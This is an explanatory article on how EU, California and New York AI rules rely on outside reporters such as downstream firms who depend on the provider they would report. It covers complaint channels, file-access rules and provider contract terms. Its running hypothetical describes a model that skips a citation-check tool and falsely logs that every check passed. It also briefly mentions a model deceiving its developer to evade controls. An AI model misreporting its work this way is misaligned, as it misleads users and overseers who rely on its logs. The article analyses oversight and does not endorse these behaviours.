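# Complaint-driven AI oversight when reporters depend on the provider they would report

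## What is complaint-driven AI oversight, and why does the reporter's dependence matter?

Complaint-driven AI oversight is a way of enforcing rules on AI companies in which a public authority relies on outsiders to report problems. These outsiders may be business customers, software firms that build on a company's model, researchers or members of the public. The authority can have its own inspectors and legal powers, but it often starts work because of a report. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists four outside sources of information under the European Union's 2024 AI Act: alerts from a scientific panel, whistleblower reports, citizens' complaints, and complaints from firms that build products on another company's model.

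Firms that build products on another company's AI model are well placed to report problems with it, because they see it used on real tasks every day. But they buy access from the company they would be reporting, and if it closes their account, they may have nothing left to sell. Researchers who test a model on free credits from its developer face a smaller version of the same problem.

### Who sees what in the supply chain

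A frontier provider is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models and sells or grants access to them. Article 3 of the AI Act, on the European Commission's AI Act pages, defines a general-purpose model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" that others can build into many products. Most customers use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the provider's computers and receive answers. The model runs on those computers and these customers never hold a copy, so the provider can stop answering their requests and can usually tell which account sent each one.

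The next party is the downstream provider, a company that builds its own AI product on a model. The Act's definition also covers a company that builds on its own model, but such a company has no outside supplier to fear. A deployer is an organisation, such as a law practice or a hospital, that uses the product in its work but didn't build it. The end user is the person who operates the product. The harm may fall on someone else, such as a client who never used the software.

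Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party in this chain typically sees only the part it manages. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines, a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model replies accordingly. The employer ends up with a formal report on file, even though each component might pass its own test.

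| Party | What it controls | What it is well placed to notice | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier provider | Training, safety tests, updates, the API | Weaknesses in its own tests; patterns across many accounts | What an answer led to in a court or clinic |
| Downstream provider | Instructions to the model, added data, product checks | Changed behaviour after an update; faults that recur across its customers | Training data, internal test results, other firms' experience |
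| Deployer | Staff, tasks, human review | Wrong results and near misses in real work | Which component caused them |
| End user or affected person | Their own use, or nothing | The harm itself | Often, which model was involved |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can use a product without knowing that a general-purpose model powers it. An injured person may therefore not know whom to name in a complaint. The downstream provider knows which model it uses, and is often the first party in the chain that can connect a run of bad results with that model.

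*AI Supply Chains* (2025) explains that a downstream developer cannot probe a supplier's model as it would a model built in-house. The developer can therefore show what the model did but seldom why, and the supplier can answer that the developer integrated it badly. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, call the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which every participant can plausibly pass the blame to another.

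### One fault, three kinds of report

A hypothetical 40-person firm sells small law practices a legal-drafting product that runs on one provider's model. When a lawyer asks for a court filing, the model writes the text and then calls a tool that looks up every case it has cited. After a model update, the firm's engineers find that on long documents the model sometimes skips the tool and still writes in the log that every citation passed. They can reproduce this in about one in sixty long documents. The provider's documentation does not mention the fault, but a support engineer hints that other customers have raised it. Hospitals and banks also use products built on this model, and a skipped check could do more damage there.

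The firm could make a complaint, which is a statement to an authority that a named provider has broken a rule, such as a duty to give downstream firms accurate information about the model. The EU has had a published channel for such complaints since July 2026, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to identify themselves.

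An incident report is a notice that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Bommasani and colleagues describe systems that collect these notices from many reporters, some required to report and others volunteering, so that regulators and companies can learn about risks that testing missed. The legal threshold can be high. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A court filing that cites an invented precedent would probably not qualify, even though a regulator would want to know about the underlying fault.

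A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing they learned of through work. The standard case would be an engineer at the provider who had seen the internal ticket about skipped checks. Bommasani and colleagues explain that whistleblower laws generally protect employees against retaliation, meaning harm done to a reporter because of the report, and that lawmakers still have to decide how far to extend this protection to contractors and other outsiders. The drafting firm could lose its supply contract, which a law written to protect jobs does not automatically cover.

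### Police patrols and fire alarms

The usual terms for this kind of oversight come from political science. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) asked why the US Congress seemed to put so little effort into watching the executive agencies to which it had delegated power. They argued that Congress sensibly preferred "fire alarm" oversight to "police patrol" oversight, and that critics had mistaken this preference for neglect. In police patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agencies' actions on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups check on agencies and call for help.

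Legislators have several reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. A patrol spends much of its time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong. Because legislators often state their goals vaguely, they may not recognise a violation until someone it hurts objects. An alarm also identifies a specific grievance, and the people who raise it have already done much of the monitoring. An agency that expects alarms may behave better even if nobody raises one.

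All of this applies to AI too, where models change every few months and no inspectorate could sample every product built on them. EU lawmakers gave almost exactly this reason in *Recital 162*, on the European Commission's AI Act pages. It says downstream providers should be able to complain in order to support monitoring by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. For AI systems more widely, the Commission expects individuals' complaints to be "an essential contribution" to enforcement. Older digital regulation offers some precedent. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023) reports that complaints triggered almost a third of the French data protection authority's investigations in 2020.

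Companies' own public disclosures would be a poor substitute for complaints. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings. The filings exist to inform investors, so the figure is weak evidence of what companies tell safety regulators in private.

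Fire-alarm oversight has known defects. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) reworked the 1984 idea as a formal model in which how much Congress learns depends partly on how hard it is for an outsider to sound the alarm. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* adds that coarse signals that take little effort to send can bias a regulator's decisions when the thing it regulates is complex. The drafting firm can easily fill in a form, but what might happen to its account afterwards makes reporting hard.

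### What the firm could lose

Before it writes to anyone, the drafting firm would have to think about losing:

- its API access, and with it the product and the revenue, for as long as a move to another model takes;
- its discount, its request limit or its place in the support queue, any of which the provider could worsen while leaving the account open;
- the free credits that pay for its testing;
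- early access to the next model, which its competitors would keep;
- the helpful engineer who answers questions that the documentation leaves open;
- some of its own customers, once law practices hear that the product logged checks that never ran.

The firm's customers might leave even if the provider took the report well. The provider controls all the other losses on the list. Whether any provider has used that power to punish someone for reporting it is an empirical question, but fear of retaliation can affect a firm's decision even without evidence that it has happened. The firm also gains fairly little from reporting, because a repaired model helps the provider's other customers just as much, including the firm's rivals. The trade publication PPC Land described filing against one's own model supplier as "a commercial decision as much as a legal one".

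### Four kinds of dependence

A reporter depends on a provider when they rely on it for something they could not easily replace or do without. This dependence takes at least four forms, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, a law against closing reporters' accounts would not stop a provider from leaving them out of its next preview.

Dependence on the service is the plainest kind. Hopkins and colleagues describe how a product comes to fit one model's quirks. Moving it to another model can require new training and testing, rebuilt engineering workflows and retrained staff, and the firm may also have to give up the provider's bundled tools. Their study analyzes roles and incentives, so it explains why switching is costly but doesn't estimate the cost, which surely varies. A firm has much less to fear if it keeps a tested second model ready or runs a downloaded model on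 its own machines. Providers' terms are often non-negotiable. Large enterprise customers can exert notable influence over their suppliers, as Hopkins and colleagues note, but a 40-person firm can't.

Reporters also depend on the provider for information. Frontier companies hold most of the data, logs and model access that a proper evaluation needs, and organisations that adopt their models rarely get the developer information required to test them in place, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. This makes a complaint harder to prove. It also gives a would-be reporter that builds a regulated product a reason to stay on good terms with the provider, because it needs the provider's documentation to comply with the law itself. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the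 EU AI Act*, describes how the downstream company uses that documentation in its risk assessment, which then informs the documentation of the finished system.

Money is the most important form of dependence for researchers and evaluators. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and asked who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access behind each. They treated a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource for the funded period, but a provider's credits as only partly the evaluator's own, because the provider can withdraw them. Projects that designed their own tests without controlling those resources never reached more than partial independence. This finding is based on documents and concerns what evaluators were in a position to do. It does not show that anyone suppressed a result.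 *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators who hope for future work from a developer may have an incentive to soften their findings. This is also a reasonable inference rather than an observed case, which would be stronger evidence.

Early access is a separate matter because almost nobody outside the company can see a model before its release. Outside access to frontier systems remains at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and often consists only of sending requests and reading the answers. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with employee-like privileges. That should let some outsiders see far more, but Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings have already appeared, and they think independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill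 of a few companies. For an ordinary customer, early access matters commercially because a preview of the next model gives it a head start, and the provider chooses who gets one.

### Turning the worry into a question

A firm with a lot to lose might still report its provider, and the regulator might still learn of a problem if the firm keeps quiet. The claim that firms keep quiet and the claim that their silence leaves the regulator uninformed therefore need separate evidence.

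A fair test of whether dependent firms report less would compare two firms that have seen the same fault, one tied to its provider and one that could switch within a week. A low complaint count alone can't show whether dependence reduces reporting, because firms that don't complain may be afraid, satisfied, or unaware that the channel exists.

If dependent firms do report less, the effect depends heavily on how many others can see the fault. Suppose 200 firms run into the skipped citation checks and each has a 1% chance of reporting them. If the firms decide independently, the chance that at least one report arrives is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With ten firms, it is about 10%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because firms that share a supplier probably share the same worry about reporting it. One report may also not be enough if the authority needs several before it acts, or if the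 firm that reports has the weakest evidence.

Anonymous channels, legal protection and inspections that need no complainant might make up for the reports lost when firms depend on the provider they would report. These measures work if dependent firms begin to report serious faults about as often as independent firms do, or if the authority finds those faults without their reports.

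## Which AI rules rely on outsiders to report, and what happens to a report?

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each give outsiders a way to report a frontier provider. Under the AI Act, a downstream provider can file a complaint alleging that its model supplier broke the law, but it must sign the complaint. Under the two state laws, anyone can file a report, but it must concern an incident far more serious than a skipped citation check, and officials may choose not to review it.

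### The drafting firm files a complaint

Article 89(2) of the AI Act gives downstream providers the right to complain to the European Commission about the provider of a general-purpose model. The right took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*. The drafting firm qualifies because it sells an AI system under its own name that contains another company's model. The definitions in SpringLex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* cover free systems as well as paid ones, so a university group that offers the public a free tool built on the API may also qualify, as may a hospital that builds its own assistant and runs it under its own name. A law practice that only buys the drafting product doesn't qualify.

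The firm next has to find a rule that the provider broke, because skipping a check in one long document out of sixty doesn't by itself make a model unlawful. The European Commission accepts complaints on this channel only about Articles 53 to 55, which cover technical documentation, information for downstream firms, copyright and the public summary of training data. For the most advanced models, they also cover risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The firm's best argument is probably based on Article 53, which requires the provider to give downstream firms enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. The provider seems to have known about the skipped checks and left them out of that documentation.

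The firm's evidence that the provider knew is the support engineer's hint. If the hint came in an email, attaching that email would strengthen the complaint but also identify the firm to anyone at the provider who read it.

A complaint has to set out the facts, the rule and the reasons for thinking the provider broke it, and it has to name the provider's point of contact. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*, for example, is a published contact page that downstream providers can use for questions about documentation. Asking there before complaining would be sensible, but it would also give the provider a record of the downstream firm's interest in the subject.

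Somebody at the firm then signs the form and emails it to the AI Office. PPC Land reports that, under the privacy statement for this channel, the Commission will not process a complaint if a mandatory field is empty. The Commission collects the signatory's full name, contact details and role. It keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file, then transfers the file to its historical archives. Case handlers in other Commission departments, national authorities and outside experts who help with the case may see the personal data.

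The Commission promises to deal with every complaint confidentially. In practice, this means that only a limited group can read it, but the complaining firm does not control who is in that group. On the Commission's general complaints tool, officials need the complainant's consent before they refer a complaint to a national authority. PPC Land noticed that the privacy statement for the downstream channel is looser. It lets the Commission pass on data if the law permits this and it is consistent with what the Commission has told the complainant.

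### From complaint to case

After filing, the firm receives a reference number, and the AI Office will write back if the complaint is ineligible or outside its remit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for these cases, sets no deadline for deciding whether to act on a complaint. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, does set a deadline when a national authority asks the AI Office to look into an AI system that the office supervises. The office must tell that authority within four months whether it will use its powers, and why if it won't.

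The Commission can question the provider, or evaluate the model, before it opens formal proceedings. If it opens proceedings because of a downstream provider's complaint and later wants to drop the case, Article 6 of the implementing regulation requires it to hear the complainant's views first. A firm whose complaint never led to proceedings has no such right, and the Commission can still close the case after hearing a complainant.

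CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, wanted even this right for complainants removed. It argued in its response to the draft regulation that the Commission should decide on closure at its own discretion, from the evidence it holds. The Commission kept the right in the final text.

### What the provider may see

A provider that loses such a case can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It therefore has a right of access to the file, which lets it see the authority's evidence against it. Article 8 of the regulation divides this access between the provider and a small outside team that acts for it.

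Nobody on the provider's side gets access to the Commission's file until the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, which tell the provider what the Commission thinks went wrong. If the Commission drops the case before then, nobody on the provider's side gets access under Article 8. The provider may still learn something about who complained from the Commission's earlier questions. For example, a formal question about missing tool calls in long legal documents would considerably narrow the list of likely complainants.

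Once the provider receives the findings, it can ask for access to the Commission's file. It gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the whole file without redactions if the provider gives the Commission their names in advance and they sign terms of disclosure. They may not share the contents with anyone who has not signed, including the provider.

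| Material | Provider's own staff | Named outside lawyers and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, before preliminary findings | No access | No access |
| Documents that the findings mention | Redacted copies | Full copies |
| Other documents that third parties supplied | No access, unless the Commission grants a non-confidential version | Full copies |
| Documents whose disclosure would harm the supplier too much | Redacted copies at most | Redacted copies or none, in exceptional cases |
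| The Commission's internal papers and its correspondence with other authorities | No access, except to information needed to prove the infringement | The same |

Within a week of getting access, the outside team may ask the Commission to let its client, the provider, have a non-confidential version of a further document, or to add more outside advisers to the circle. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, where the provider could not otherwise defend itself properly. It asks the party that supplied the document for consent and, if that party refuses, sets the terms itself.

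The provider may use what it obtains only for the case at hand and for related proceedings under the AI Act. Using a complainant's documents to decide whose contract to end would break this limit, but the regulation contains no specific penalty for this, and the complainant would have trouble proving that the provider had done it.

CCIA Europe called the access allowed by the draft "overly broad and disproportionate". It feared for source code and trade secrets, and wanted the Commission to disclose documents only to people who needed to know their contents. It also thought one week was too short to object to the Commission's planned release of information marked confidential. The Commission kept the one-week limit but gave providers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft. CCIA had asked for four weeks. CCIA did not raise the position of complainants, but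 a stricter need-to-know rule would have protected them as well.

### Can the Commission keep the firm's name from the provider?

No article of the regulation expressly protects a complainant's identity, but none rules out protecting it. The firm would have to argue that its name, and any detail that reveals it, is "other confidential information" under Article 9.

This is a good argument, because the regulation does not confine confidentiality to trade secrets and the firm could explain that it would lose its whole product if the provider closed its account. There is a precedent in EU competition law. Under its 2005 notice on access to the file, the Commission can treat information that would identify a complainant as confidential if the complainant has a justified wish to stay anonymous. The notice was written partly to protect customers, since a powerful supplier might retaliate against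 them. However, it does not govern AI Act cases, and the AI Act rules are so new that there is little practice to go on.

Article 9(2) is one of several provisions that make the firm's position less secure. Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents, such as a complainant, is deemed to agree that the Commission may grant access to them under Article 8. The redactions still apply because Article 8 itself provides for them, but the firm cannot hand over its test results on condition that the provider's lawyers never read them.

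Redaction also takes work. The Commission can set a deadline for the firm to mark each confidential passage, justify the confidentiality of each, and prepare a redacted version. If the firm misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A large company would pass this work to its lawyers, but in a 40-person firm it may fall to the engineer who found the fault.

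The Commission can also overrule the firm. If it decides that a confidentiality claim is unfounded, or that there is an overriding interest in disclosure, it tells the firm what it intends to release. The firm has one week to object. If the firm objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision, and it must wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

Even if the claim succeeded, the outside team would normally still see the firm's name. The Commission could hide it from them too only in exceptional circumstances, where the likely harm to the firm outweighs the value of the full document to the defence. It might agree to do so if the name added nothing to the provider's defence. That would be harder to justify if the provider wanted to argue that the firm had integrated the model badly, because the firm's identity and code would then be part of the dispute.

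The firm can therefore hope to keep its name from the provider's managers, possibly until the case ends, but it has to sign the form before it knows whether the Commission will agree.

### Who has no formal route

The law practices that use the drafting product cannot file under Article 89(2), because they supply no AI system of their own. Article 85 of the *EU AI Act*, however, lets any person or organisation complain about an infringement of the Act to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on the market. The authority must take such complaints into account when it plans its work.

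Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains that consumers, companies and public interest groups may all use the AI Office's online tool for Article 85 complaints. The European Commission excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55 from this tool and accepts complaints only about AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. These are mainly systems that developers have built on their own models, such as chatbots, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines.

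The drafting product is neither, so a law practice would have to take a complaint about it to a national authority. The drafting firm would then end up explaining a fault in its product that it did not cause and cannot repair, and the case would not cover the rules on the model's documentation. A lawyer who had used the provider's own chatbot could complain to the AI Office about the chatbot, but still not about a breach of the model rules.

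Independent researchers have a similar problem. Suppose a university lab finds the skipped checks by testing the API, and also finds signs that the provider's published risk assessment is wrong. Articles 53 to 55 are the relevant rules, and the lab may know more about them than most downstream firms. But it has no right to lodge a complaint unless it also supplies a product built on the model.

Its best alternative is the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for being classified as a systemic-risk model. The alert must give reasons and name the provider's point of contact. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate. A researcher can pass evidence to a panel member, but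 Article 90 gives the researcher no right to an alert or a reply. These criteria would also exclude many ordinary faults, probably including the one in the drafting product.

This route does offer more secrecy, because the alert comes from the panel and the researcher need not appear as a complainant. The implementing regulation also excludes the panel's confidential information, correspondence and internal documents from the provider's right of access. However, the Commission may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

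Anyone can also write an ordinary letter to the AI Office, which may start work on its own initiative. Letter writers do not get the hearing before closure that Article 6 guarantees to downstream providers. People with a professional connection to a provider can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which accepts anonymous reports.

The EU has given the formal right to complain about models to the group most likely to depend on those models commercially. Patients and well-funded university labs would lose nothing if a provider closed their accounts, but they have to persuade someone else to act.

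### Incident reports that go through the provider

Incident reporting differs because the main duty falls on the provider. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Providers file these reports through EU SEND, a secure document service, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* states that the Commission has also published a standard form for these reports.

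The deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model;
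- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties.

Providers often won't see the harm themselves, so signatories of the code commit to considering ways to learn of incidents from outside sources. They can search news reports, research papers and incident databases, and make it easier for downstream firms and users to send them information. Where an authority has a direct reporting channel, they can point people to it. A downstream firm that takes the easiest route will often tell the provider, which will then judge whether the event was serious enough to report to the AI Office.

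Article 73 adds another reporting duty, for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of how people use them. The company that makes the finished system must report serious incidents to a national authority, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, but within ten days for a death and two for the gravest disruptions. If the AI Office supervises the system, the company reports instead to the AI Office, which passes the relevant information to the national authority. The European Commission has consulted on draft guidance and a form for these reports (*AI Act*, 2025).

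Deployers have their own duty to report under Article 26(5). Suppose a hospital uses a high-risk triage product that a medical software firm built on the same model as the drafting product. The model skips a check on drug interactions, the log records the check as done, and a patient suffers serious harm. Once the hospital identifies this as a serious incident, it must immediately inform the software firm first, and then any importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the software firm, it takes over the firm's duty to report under Article 73.

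This order makes sense because the software firm can switch off the feature for every hospital within hours, which no authority could do. But it also means that a hospital can't report to the regulator without the firm knowing, because the firm hears first. The firm is then in the same position with its model provider. It must investigate the cause and will struggle to do so without the model provider's help, so it will probably have to tell the model provider too.

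A legal duty also makes reporting easier to explain, because the hospital can tell its supplier that it had no choice, while a firm that complains voluntarily can't. Nobody can yet observe how well this works with high-risk systems, because the EU's July 2026 amendments postponed until December 2027 at the earliest the duties for such systems, including the hospital's duty to tell the provider first.

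### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers, the law's term for companies that train the largest models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public may also report them. New York copied much of this in the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

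| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
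| Developers' reports | Officials must review them | Officials must review them |
| Reports from the public | Officials may review them | Officials may review them |
| First annual summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer that fails to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both laws count the same four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. Three are tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or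 more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The drafting firm's problem resembles the fourth part a little, since the model writes a false entry in a log. But the log belongs to the firm, and nobody could plausibly connect a missed citation check with 50 deaths, so the problem would not count as a critical safety incident under either state's scheme. If one patient died after a model skipped a drug check, a hospital's report would probably not count either, unless the death resulted from a loss of control of the model. Both schemes cover disasters and warnings of disasters, and most faults that a customer sees in daily work are much less serious.

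California asks for less information than Brussels from someone with a serious enough incident to report. The law requires the reporting mechanism to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but not the reporter's name. The public can report confidentially through the live portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law exempts the reports from public records requests and has no equivalent of the EU's rules on access to the file, although ordinary court rules on evidence would apply if the state's Attorney General sued a developer.

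The reporter also gets less in return, because officials have no duty to reply to a member of the public or to hear from them before dropping the matter. If a developer and an outsider send conflicting accounts of one event, California officials must review the developer's account but may ignore the outsider's. The New York office will have the same choice under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. That law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or company was responsible for the harm, so a downstream firm that reports an incident might have to defend its own work.

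California's confidentiality rules mostly protect the developer. When officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. They are not required to consider what might happen to an outsider who filed the report. The Attorney General's separate yearly summary of employees' reports must protect the employees' confidentiality, but the provision on incident summaries doesn't require the same protection for customers or researchers. CalMatters (2025) added that even the reports lawmakers receive may omit information that companies have claimed as trade secrets.

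California may soon ask more of developers. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). In November, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

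### How many reports have arrived

The Commission's pages for its downstream channel and its general tool include no complaint counts, and California's portal page includes no count of incident reports. The EU's downstream channel is only a few months old, and California's first yearly summary is not due until 2027.

That summary may not show much about dependence. It will contain anonymised, aggregated information about incidents that officials have reviewed, so it can leave out public reports that nobody reviewed. SB 53 does not require separate figures for developers and outsiders, or for customers and people with no commercial tie to the developer. The EU's implementing regulation does not oblige the Commission to publish any complaint numbers. Every complainant on the downstream channel must explain how it uses the model, so the Commission could produce a useful count fairly easily if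 it also asked how quickly the firm could move to another model.

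## How can a provider cut off a customer or researcher, and has it done so after a report?

The standard contracts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let the company suspend a business customer quickly, and Anthropic's and Google's also let it end the contract without giving a reason. Providers have used such powers against commercial rivals, against a toymaker whose talking bear gave children dangerous answers, and against a company that had apparently done nothing wrong. None of the cases below shows a provider cutting off a customer or researcher for reporting the provider to an authority. In the closest case, an AI image company banned an artist who had published evidence of copying.

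### What the contracts allow

A suspension stops a customer's access while the contract continues, and a termination ends the contract. Suspension is probably the bigger worry for the drafting firm, because it can happen overnight. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow suspension when Anthropic "reasonably believes" that a customer, or any of the customer's users, is breaking Anthropic's policies. If one law practice misused the drafting product, the firm could lose access for every practice it serves. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice, but doesn't promise to give it in advance.

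The agreement OpenAI published for business customers in May 2025 is a little more protective. If one user misbehaves, OpenAI can ask the customer to close that user's account, and can close it itself if the customer is slow. It can suspend the whole service if the customer breaks the agreement or OpenAI's policies, if the law requires it, or in a "security emergency", which includes any use that could reasonably expose OpenAI to liability. It must make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, unless it needs to act sooner.

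Google sells its Gemini models by two routes, with very different terms. On Google Cloud, its business computing platform, Google (2025) gives customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable use policy before it suspends them. But another clause lets Google immediately suspend a customer that breaks any of a list of restrictions, one of which bans breaches of the acceptable use policy. Read literally, the contract lets Google skip the 24 hours.

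A developer can also buy the Gemini API directly. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) require these customers to accept the company's general API terms, in which Google (2021) reserves the right to end access "for any reason and at any time".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud | Gemini API, bought directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before suspension | Not guaranteed | Reasonable efforts, unless speed is necessary | 24 hours for policy breaches; none on other grounds | None required |
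| Ending the contract without a breach | 30 days' notice | Only by not renewing it | 30 days' notice | At any time |
| Ending it for a serious breach | 30 days to put it right | 30 days to put it right | 30 days, or at once if Google judges the breach incurable | At any time |
| Where disputes go | 45 days of talks, then arbitration | 60 days of talks, then arbitration | Courts in Santa Clara, California | Courts in Santa Clara, California |
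| Usual ceiling on damages | 12 months' fees; nothing for a permitted suspension | 12 months' fees, with no ceiling for wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees | Six months' fees |

Google added the exception for incurable breaches only recently. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded it in September 2026.

Anthropic, or Google on either route, could therefore punish a customer for complaining by ending the contract without giving a reason. OpenAI would need to find a breach or wait for the contract to come up for renewal. If it terminated for a breach, the customer would immediately owe any minimum spending it had promised. None of these clauses lists a complaint to an authority as a ground for suspension, but none protects a customer that makes one. Other laws may limit how a provider can use these rights, though the customer would probably be invoking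 them after losing the service.

Contesting a suspension takes time that a small firm may not have. Google has an appeals page for cloud customers, who must explain what caused the problem, how they fixed it and whether they acted intentionally. A customer that had done nothing wrong would find those questions hard to answer. Under Anthropic's terms, either side can ask a court for an urgent order, so a customer could request one that restored its access. OpenAI's agreement also exempts urgent court orders from arbitration, but only those to stop misuse of its services or infringement of intellectual property, which mostly helps OpenAI.

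The drafting firm could also recover little money. Suppose it pays $25,000 a month for the API and earns $200,000 a month from its product. A three-month suspension would cost it $600,000 in revenue. Under Anthropic's terms, the firm could recover nothing if the contract permits the suspension. If the contract does not permit it, the firm could claim for breach, but the terms exclude lost revenue from that claim too.

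### What a customer may test and disclose

A provider might also find that a customer broke its terms while investigating or reporting the fault. OpenAI forbids customers to bypass its "protective measures or safety mitigations", and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) contain a similar ban. The drafting firm would not have broken these rules, because it found the skipped checks by sending ordinary long documents. A researcher who wants to show that a model's safeguards fail usually has to try to defeat them, so the provider could truthfully say that the researcher broke the rules. Google's general API terms also forbid users to mask their identity, which rules out testing from an account in another name.

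Confidentiality clauses may also limit what a firm can show an authority. Under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, customers own the model's answers to their requests, and the firm can generally share its own logs. But the support engineer's emailed remark about other customers' faults might be confidential under Anthropic's terms, which cover anything a party would reasonably understand to be confidential. The firm may disclose such information if the law requires it to, but downstream providers are not required to complain.

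The firm can therefore safely prove that the model skips checks, but it may have to risk breaching its contract to show that the provider knew. An arbitrator might well refuse to enforce a confidentiality clause against a report to a regulator, but a 40-person firm would need legal advice before relying on that.

Complaining publicly is riskier than complaining privately. OpenAI's agreement bars both sides from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. Google Cloud's clause covers press releases, blog posts, speeches and social media posts about the customer's use of the service, so a blog post about the skipped checks would arguably need Google's consent. Anthropic's publicity clause doesn't restrict customers in this way.

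### Making the service worse

A provider can also hurt a customer without closing its account. Google's general API terms let it limit the number of requests "in our sole discretion", and Anthropic supplies its service "as available". Changes to published prices take effect after 14 days at OpenAI and 30 at Anthropic, but they apply to everyone, so declining to renew a negotiated discount would be an easier way to punish one firm. OpenAI can also reduce a discount when a customer lowers its committed volume, so a firm that moves half its requests to a second supplier as insurance may pay a higher price for the rest.

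Nobody has a right to early access. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) do not guarantee that a preview will ever become generally available, and its 2025 agreement allows the company to change a preview without notice. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its new model, Sol, to approved customers at President Trump's request, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

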